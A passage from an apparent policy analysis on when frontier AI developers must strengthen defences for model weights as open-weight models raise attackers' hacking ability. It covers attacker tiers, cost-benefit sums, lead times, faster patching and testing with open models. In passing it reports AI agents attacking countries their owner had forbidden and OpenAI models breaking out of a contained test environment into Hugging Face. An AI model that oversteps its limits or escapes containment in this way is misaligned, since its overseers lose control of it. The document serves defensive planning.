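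| Criminal group (OC3) | a targeted attack by about ten experts | faster attacks on more targets | a private harness, very large token budgets |
| Insider (OC3) | good access, limited hacking skill | good access and much of the missing skill | the developer's own internal models |
| State, standard operation (OC4) | 100 specialists and state resources | more operations with the same staff | a model the state has trained further |
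| State, top priority (OC5) | years of work by 1,000 specialists | more scale, little new skill | a private model near or beyond the released frontier |

The floor assumption changes a developer's plans most for attackers at the lower end of the scale. RAND says a system at SL3 must already allow for attackers with zero-days. Under the floor assumption, a developer must also allow for zero-days from lone professionals, the attackers that SL2 is meant to stop. SL2 doesn't cover insiders either, so a frontier developer can no longer treat it as adequate protection for its weights.

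### What can raise an attacker above the floor?

Attackers with the same open-weight model can get very different results depending on how much they spend on running it. In Lyptus's tests, allowing ten million extra tokens for each failed task more than tripled one closed model's time horizon. If open models respond similarly, a criminal group with $1 million can get considerably more from GLM-5.3 than a lone hacker with $10,000.

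Further training can add even more capability, as GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 show. An attacker would need a lot of computing power and staff who know how to train large models, so this is mainly a concern with states. Building a good harness takes fewer resources, and an attacker with a private one exceeds the open-weight minimum until someone publishes one as good.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, treats a single round of capability tests on one of the company's models as a lower bound, because better harnesses and methods may later get more out of the model. A developer should also treat published scores for open-weight models as lower bounds.

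Organised groups can also get large-scale access to closed models, as the fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's distillation case show. But the provider may ban an account halfway through an attack, so a developer should expect criminals to have help from frontier models some of the time but not throughout a long operation.

Little is publicly known about states' private models. A government could train its own, or require a company in its territory to hand over a model before release. A prudent developer would assume that an OC5 attacker has a model at least as good as the best released one, with no safeguards.

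The developer has the most control over access to its own models. A thief who steals the weights of an unreleased model can gain capabilities beyond those of any released model, and use them to attack other developers or the same one again. An intruder may not need the weights. Anthropic recommends that developers of the most capable models account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public products. An intruder who takes over an employee's account could use such a tool from inside the network.

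### What AI help does not supply

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, 15 of which are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting software flaws, stolen passwords or badly configured systems. Open-weight models help most with these 15, and may have made one of them, a large supply of zero-days, realistic for small groups. RAND's experts disagreed about how feasible that was in 2024, and Z.ai has since reported that GLM-5.3 found more than 2,000 vulnerabilities.

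Another 12 of the 38 depend on people or physical access, including bribery, extortion, getting an accomplice hired and breaking into a building. A model can draft a message to an employee who might take a bribe, but it can't supply the money or make an extortion threat credible. The other 11, which include eavesdropping and attacks through suppliers, are mixed.

This is only partly reassuring, because small groups can do some of these things without AI. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human intelligence (getting information through people) as the most serious kind of threat to training methods. They thought even the weakest attackers could exploit careless talk, former employees and exposed passwords, but that amateurs and lone professionals would find it much harder to tamper with hardware on its way to the developer.

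Attackers also need information about their target. A model can collect what employees have published about their work, but it can't look up which machines hold the weights or which alarms protect them. An intruder has to find this out from inside, through an employee or by exploring the network, and exploring risks detection.

States also have the advantage of patience. According to RAND, most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them. Staying hidden that long takes restraint, but the PaperCut agents attacked countries that their owner had told them to avoid. The developer should therefore assume that AI makes a criminal group's attacks faster, but not that it makes them as quiet as an intelligence service's.

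### Should a developer plan for help that attackers only might have?

The fifth premise of the floor assumption is that a defender must plan for what attackers could have. Such planning is sound for some losses and wasteful for others. For example, a shop loses little by waiting for evidence of a new kind of theft, because it will notice the loss, replace the stock and improve its locks.

A developer that waits for evidence that a model has leaked may get it too late. RAND noted in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly. A thief can copy weights without altering the originals, so, as SecurityWeek points out, their theft and misuse could go unnoticed.

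These features make early spending more attractive, but the developer still has to compare its cost with the benefit. Let *q* be the probability that attackers use open-weight help against the developer this year. If they do, the chance of theft is *p*₀ with the old defences and *p*₁ with stronger ones. *L* is the loss from a theft and *c* is the yearly cost of the stronger defences. They are worth having if

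*q* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *c*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a theft would cost $10 billion. Stronger defences cost $60 million a year and reduce the chance of theft from 5% to 2% if attackers have AI help. In that case they prevent an expected loss of $300 million, so they are worth buying if *q*, the chance that attackers have the help, is above 20%, even if the developer thinks attackers probably don't have it.

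The same reasoning can count against preparing for the worst case. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a leading state makes the developer a top priority this year, and that defences costing $500 million a year would cut its chance of stealing the model from 80% to 40%. If a theft would cost $10 billion, the expected saving is $400 million, which is less than the defences cost. If a theft would cost $15 billion, the saving is $600 million and the defences are worth having. A developer that leaves the harm a thief could do to the public with the model out of its estimate may therefore spend too little.

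Stronger security can slow research. For SL4 and SL5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Some of OpenAI's recent safeguards give a rough idea of the burden, although they are meant to control its own models, not to stop thieves. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring takes about 20% extra computing power. eWeek reports that OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards.

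RAND's *The Digital Underworld* argued against worst-case planning in 2016, advising organisations to spend more on likely threats and less on the "nightmare scenarios" that software vendors describe. Martin Libicki, a RAND scientist, said that attackers can bring down a network "but very few want to".

Libicki's point about motive still holds, because AI help doesn't give anyone a reason to attack. The floor assumption covers only what attackers can do, so a developer has to estimate separately how many want to attack. That number may be small for most organisations. But a frontier model's weights are worth billions to a rival, so its developer has less reason to expect attackers to lose interest.

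### Does a single floor erase the differences between attackers?

Sorting attackers into categories is useful even if a lone hacker and an intelligence service both have GLM-5.3. Without the categories, a developer would spend either too little on defending against states or too much on defending against amateurs.

Open-weight models set a minimum only for attackers' cyber capability. RAND's categories also depend on money, people, time and access, and a downloaded model doesn't make these equal. It can even increase the differences between attackers, because a rich attacker can run more copies for longer.

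The objection is partly right about hacking skill. Anthropic concludes from its study of banned accounts that the old ways of telling high-risk attackers from low-risk ones work less well now that AI can link the stages of an attack. A developer should therefore give less weight to an attacker's technical reputation and more to what the attacker can spend and who they know inside the company.

A developer can also protect different assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its training methods at level 2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. A stolen training method is useful mainly to someone with the computing power and engineers to apply it. A small gang could sell the method to such a buyer, but it has more to gain from weights, which it can use on a rented server.

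### Which attackers do developers say they defend against?

In May 2025, Anthropic judged its ASL-3 security standard, which it uses for some of its more dangerous models, by whether the weights were "highly protected against non-state attackers". That month, it also excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the standard. It had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

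Each strong open-weight release makes non-state attackers more capable, so Anthropic has to keep improving its defences to meet the same standard. But these releases could also reduce what the standard requires against insiders, because an ordinary employee with a good model at home may be able to do what only a sophisticated insider could do before. If Anthropic counts such employees as sophisticated, the standard covers fewer and fewer insiders.

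In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. For models that could help design new biological weapons or automate AI research, it recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 across the industry, but doesn't promise to reach this alone. The recommendation depends on how capable the strongest plausible attackers are, so it should become stricter as AI helps them more, but the policy doesn't specify how much help to assume. Anthropic has also started research projects on unconventional ways to protect against the best-resourced attackers.

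OpenAI is less specific about attackers. The security section of its May framework covers encryption, multi-person approval for access to unreleased weights, staff screening and monitoring for unusual activity. It names insiders as a threat but doesn't rank outside attackers or mention that AI could help them. Yet in the same document, OpenAI warns that a model could remove the bottlenecks that stop small organisations from expanding their cyber operations. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) stated that malicious actors were already using AI to scale attacks and lower barriers to entry. So OpenAI accounts for AI-assisted attackers when it assesses danger to others, but not in its public description of how it protects its own weights.

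OpenAI's private threat model may well include them, since companies have good reasons to keep details of their defences secret. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the company's 2025 safety framework, asked OpenAI to state which attackers it planned to withstand and which it did not. The framework could name a RAND category and the level of AI help OpenAI assumes attackers have without telling them much about its defences. Outsiders could then check whether that level is at least as high as the best open-weight model provides.

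## When must stronger defences be in place?

A defence has to work by the day attackers can download a model capable enough to make it necessary. Some defences take so long to build that a developer must start before any model, open or closed, is that capable.

### Counting back from a release

Suppose a closed model with a new hacking ability comes out on date R, an open-weight model matches it L months later, and a defence has a lead time of P months, from decision to working order. The defence must be ready at R + L, so

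latest start = R + L − P

If open-weight models lag a closed model by six months and the defence takes 15 months to put in place, work must start nine months before the closed model's release. This start date comes from subtracting the lag from the time the defence takes, not from any agency's guidance. The table gives the latest start for other lags, and for a defence that takes six months.

| Lag (L) | 15-month defence | 6-month defence |
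|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 8 months before R | 1 month after R |
| 6 months | 9 months before R | on R |
| 4 months | 11 months before R | 2 months before R |
| 0 (attacker already has the closed model) | 15 months before R | 6 months before R |

The right lag depends on whom the defence has to stop. Against a gang with a downloaded model, a developer should assume a lag of four months, the cautious end of the four-to-twelve-month range. Against attackers who use the closed model itself through stolen accounts, it should assume zero. Even zero may be too long for an intelligence service with a private model. iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate, a Five Eyes agency, considers it "no longer safe" to assume that hostile actors trail the frontier by many months, because capable models are rapidly getting cheaper to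 run.

For some defences, the date by which work needed to start has already passed. GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke through AISI's hardest simulated network, came out in November 2026. The NCSC expects open models to reach comparable ability during 2027, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). They would do so in March 2027 if they lag by four months, or in November 2027 if they lag by twelve. A 15-month project that starts in December 2026 will finish in March 2028, after both dates. To finish in time, it needed to start in December 2025 for the shorter lag or August 2026 for the longer one.

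A developer that has missed the deadline for stronger defences should still start building them, because attackers will keep the capabilities they have and later models will add to them. Until the defences are ready, the developer can keep fewer copies of its weights, on fewer machines, and let fewer people use them, although this slows research.

### How much warning does internal testing give?

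A frontier developer can measure a new ability in its own model before releasing it. If it does so W months before the release date R, and an open-weight model catches up L months after R, the developer has W + L months of warning.

Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before selected outsiders did. With a four-month lag, that gives about five and a half months of warning, which is almost enough for a defence that takes six months to put in place. SemiAnalysis assumed that Anthropic had Claude Fable 5 for 114 days before release. With that delay and a six-month lag, the warning is just under ten months, so a defence that takes 15 months would still be more than five months late. A developer therefore has to start the longest projects on a forecast, before its own tests confirm an ability. For example, it could start when its models get halfway through an exercise that none of them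 can yet finish.

Holding a model back lengthens W, but it doesn't necessarily give the developer more time in total, because open-weight developers may reach the same ability on their own schedule, whether or not anyone has released a closed model with it.

If a rival is ahead, the developer gets no extra warning, so W is zero. It learns of the ability when the rival announces it, at the earliest. If the rival uses the model internally for months without saying so, the developer may not know that it needs to prepare.

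Tests can also underestimate a model. AISI called its results on the hardest network, Zero Energy, "a floor, not a ceiling". KBY Technologies reports that the network took five months to build and that models solved it the first time AISI used it. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, so a test that recorded only success or failure would have given no warning that Astra would succeed. Counting the steps a model completes gives an earlier signal.

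Finally, an open model may catch up sooner than expected. The blogger jyn estimates that Z.ai's GLM models usually lag closed models by three to six months, but GLM-5.3 narrowly beat the leading closed models on CyberGym, so it had no lag on that skill. A developer that had counted on a four-month lag for every skill would have strengthened its defences too late for this one.

### Which defences take weeks, and which take years?

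Reviewing code with AI is one of the quicker defences. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how the browser's developers fixed a first set of flaws that Anthropic sent them in February 2026, then fixed 423 security bugs in April, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Mozilla built its harness on its existing automated testing systems, so a company without such systems should expect to take longer than two months. The repairs also required code from more than 100 people.

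Faster patching takes somewhat longer to put in place, because a company has to know what software it runs, test updates and arrange who installs them. In June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), ordered federal agencies to fix their most dangerous vulnerabilities sooner. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that agencies had 60 days to change their processes and 180 days to meet the new deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, gave its suppliers just under six months to adopt matching rules. A well-staffed AI company could probably move faster than a government department. But by the arithmetic above, a company that needs the full six months should start two months before the closed model's release.

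Public figures for the largest projects are harder to find. The lead times labelled "assumed" in the table are rough guesses for illustration, and a developer should replace them with estimates from its own engineers and contractors.

| Defence | Lead time | AI-assisted attack it blunts | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking services off the internet | weeks (assumed) | mass scanning, zero-days in exposed software | attacks through browsers, email or staff |
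| Phishing-resistant login | 1–3 months (assumed) | convincing fake messages, stolen passwords | theft of a session that is already logged in |
| AI-assisted code review | about 2 months at Mozilla | zero-days in the developer's own code | flaws in suppliers' software |
| Faster patching | up to 6 months under CISA's order | exploits built from published fixes | zero-days |
| Isolated network for weights | about a year (assumed) | spread from a staff laptop to the weights | insiders with access |
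| Hardware limits on access to weights | 1–2 years (assumed) | bulk copying by an intruder already inside | theft of small secrets, tampering |
| Rebuilt data centres | 2 years or more (assumed) | hacking combined with break-ins or doctored equipment | bribed or coerced staff |

The quick defences at the top are worth finishing first because they protect against the lone professionals who gain the most skill from an open-weight model, as well as against organised groups and states. The slow defences at the bottom mostly protect weights against those groups and states.

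### Defences that don't depend on the attacker's skill

Patching, code review and monitoring depend on defenders acting faster than attackers, and a better model helps attackers act first. Other defences block a method of attack completely. For example, a passkey is a login method that works only on the genuine website, so staff can't use it on a fake site, however persuasive an AI-written message is.

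Mozilla has direct evidence of this difference. Security researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which objects in a JavaScript program take their behaviour. Mozilla made the templates unchangeable by default instead of fixing each case separately. When it later used AI to search Firefox for flaws, its logs showed many attempts to escape in this way, which the change had stopped. The change blocked only that route, and GLM-5.3 still built working attacks on Firefox that autumn by other means.

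A hardware limit on outgoing data protects weights in a similar way. If the machines that hold 744 gigabytes of weights can send out only one gigabyte a day, copying the weights takes more than two years, whichever model the attacker has. Reducing the weights' precision first might halve that, but the monitoring team would still have a year to notice. The limit has to be set in equipment that an intruder can't reconfigure over the network. It is easier to impose on storage machines than on those that send answers to millions of customers. It doesn't protect a training method that fits in a short document.

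For higher-risk environments, the NCSC recommends privileged access workstations, separate computers that staff use only for sensitive work. It also wants software makers to adopt memory-safe programming languages and containment technologies such as CHERI, a processor design that limits which parts of memory each part of a program can use. These prevent whole classes of flaw, but rewriting old code and replacing processors takes years.

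### Why patching speed comes first

Companies could once take two weeks to install a security fix without much risk, because few attackers could quickly turn the fix into an exploit. In Epoch's Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 turned a fix into an exploit in as little as 12 hours.

Suppose an attacker needs two days to build an exploit. A company that installs fixes after 14 days is exposed for 12 days each time, and one that takes three days is exposed for one. If the attacker needs only 12 hours, the faster company is exposed for two and a half days, and it would have to install fixes within 12 hours to avoid exposure. Many organisations are much slower than either company. CyberScoop cites Verizon data for 2025 in which the median time to fully fix a flaw that attackers were already known to exploit was 43 days. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier.

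The number of fixes that attackers can study is also growing. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes NCSC head Richard Horne as saying that the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month.

Faster patching therefore deserves attention before the other defences. It counters something a downloadable model can already do, and a company can speed up its patching within months, largely with tools and staff it has. jyn argues that deploying fixes is now harder than finding flaws, and advises organisations to measure the full time from when a flaw is reported to when its fix is installed.

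A developer controls only part of the patch gap, because it normally has to wait for the software's maker to ship the finished update. For browsers, the developer also needs to limit what an attacker can reach from an employee's everyday computer, which is the purpose of privileged access workstations. Rushing to install updates can break systems or let in a tampered-with update. Qualys' *Key Insights from the NCSC’s Vulnerability Management Guidance* (2024) recommends taking updates only from trusted sources and installing them in phases, so that a fault shows up on a few machines first.

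### What did governments advise in 2026?

Governments mostly told organisations to do familiar things faster. On 1 May, in the NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026), the agency's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, warned of a rush of security updates. *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the agency advised organisations to secure internet-facing systems first and then work inwards, to switch on automatic updates, and to replace equipment that no longer gets updates. *NCSC Warns UK to Prepare for AI-Driven Patch Wave* (Ramirez, 2026) adds that the NCSC reissued its guidance on vulnerabilities the same day, with "update by default" as the first of five principles.

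The Five Eyes statement of 22 June, which the NSA published, lists five actions: exposing fewer systems, patching faster, dealing with unsupported technology, tightening control over who can log in to what, and rehearsing for incidents. It warns that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months, but it sets no numerical targets.

CISA's order gives federal agencies three days to fix a flaw in an internet-facing system if attackers already exploit it and can automate the attack, according to The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*. If the flaw gives an attacker complete control, the agency must also check whether someone has already broken in, because installing a fix doesn't remove an intruder. If attackers can't automate the attack and don't gain complete control, the agency has up to two weeks.

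CISA tried the rules on one large agency's vulnerabilities. Only 1% fell under the three-day deadline, and about 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, still doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day deadline. He expects such deadlines to come up often.

A frontier developer could adopt these rules with one change. CISA's three-day deadline depends on evidence that attackers already exploit the flaw, which made sense when few people could build an exploit. A developer that follows the floor assumption should instead treat a flaw as exploited as soon as the best open-weight model can build an exploit for it, which the developer can test.

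The NCSC has set the tightest target. Its older guidance, as Qualys summarised it in 2024, allowed five days to patch internet-facing services and 14 for internal systems. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (1 December 2026) responded to the Zero Energy results. KBY Technologies reports that the agency now wants organisations to patch systems at the edge of the internet "within hours (rather than days)" and to watch them continuously for signs of a break-in. It recommends passkeys wherever possible. It says organisations that can't scan, patch or monitor an exposed system should plan to replace or remove it and meanwhile assume that someone may already have broken in. The NCSC also considers most risk analyses from 2025 or earlier out of date.

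This advice is for organisations in general. A frontier developer has more valuable assets than most, so it should treat the targets as a minimum. The advice also mainly covers the quick defences, so it gives a developer little help in deciding when to start work on isolated networks or new data centres.

### Using open-weight models as the test attacker

A developer can find out what attackers could do to its network with the latest open-weight model by using that model to attack a copy of the network. It should repeat this test at each major open-weight release. In 2026 these included GLM-5.2 in June, Kimi K3 in July, GLM-5.3 in August and Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

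The exercises should start from several positions, such as the open internet, an employee's laptop and the account of a dishonest researcher. In some, the model should work from fixes the company has just installed. The testers should give the model a good harness and a generous token budget, and they shouldn't count a refusal as a successful defence. They should record how far the model got, how long it took, what it cost and when the monitoring team noticed. The copy needs strict isolation from real systems, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment that was supposed to contain them.

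One or two failed attempts aren't enough to show that a model can't complete an exercise. A model that succeeds in one run out of ten on average has a 35% chance of failing all of ten runs and a 4% chance of failing all of thirty. Thirty range runs with GLM-5.2 would cost less than $1,400 at AISI's price of about $46 each. Most of the expense is in building the exercises. Mozilla found it trivial to swap in a new model once its own system for finding flaws was working.

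A developer can preview what attackers with open-weight models will probably be able to do later by running the same exercises on its own unreleased models.

The developer should decide in advance which results will bring work forward. For example:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| An open model turns a published fix into an exploit faster than the company installs fixes | Set a deadline shorter than the model's time, and disconnect affected systems that can't meet it |
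| An open model gets from a laptop to the weights in any run | Close the route at once and bring forward the isolated network |
| An open model reaches its goal before the monitoring team can contain it | Let the monitoring system cut off suspicious machines automatically |
| An open model matches a closed one in under four months | Recalculate every start date with the shorter lag |
| An unreleased model of the developer's own finishes an exercise that no open model can | Start every defence whose lead time is as long as the remaining warning or longer |

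Waiting for reports of attacks would be slower. According to Martin, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the number of newly discovered flaws on 3 November. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements don't cover quite the same thing, but a developer that waited for the NCSC's report would have acted almost three months after Z.ai released GLM-5.3. By then, according to Martin, organisations in several sectors had reported incidents.

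### Can such triggers mislead?

A sceptic could object that test scores are a poor basis for expensive decisions. AISI acknowledges that its simulated networks have no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a real company. Scores can also be too low if elicitation is weak. Even careful tests sometimes go wrong, and KBY Technologies notes that a configuration error in Zero Energy started the models with more internal access than AISI intended.

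This is a good argument against triggers based on public benchmarks. It is weaker against triggers based on exercises on a copy of the developer's own network, with its real defences running and its monitoring staff on duty. Those exercises measure what the developer needs to know, and no AI company can train its models on them. The exercises can still miss an attack route that nobody thought to include in the copy.

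How much harm a false alarm does also depends on the response. Shortening a patching deadline a month too early does little harm, but rebuilding a data centre is expensive, so a developer might want two kinds of evidence before bringing a rebuild forward, such as its own exercise and an independent test by AISI or CAISI. If a developer acts on every doubtful result, its engineers will also stop taking the alarms seriously.

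Missed alarms are more dangerous, and the managers who would have to pay for an early start have a motive to miss them. They may be tempted to pick easier exercises or explain away an awkward result, so someone outside their teams should run the tests. The triggers should be able to bring the start date forward but never push it back. If nothing has set them off by R + L − P, with R taken from the developer's best forecast, work should start anyway.
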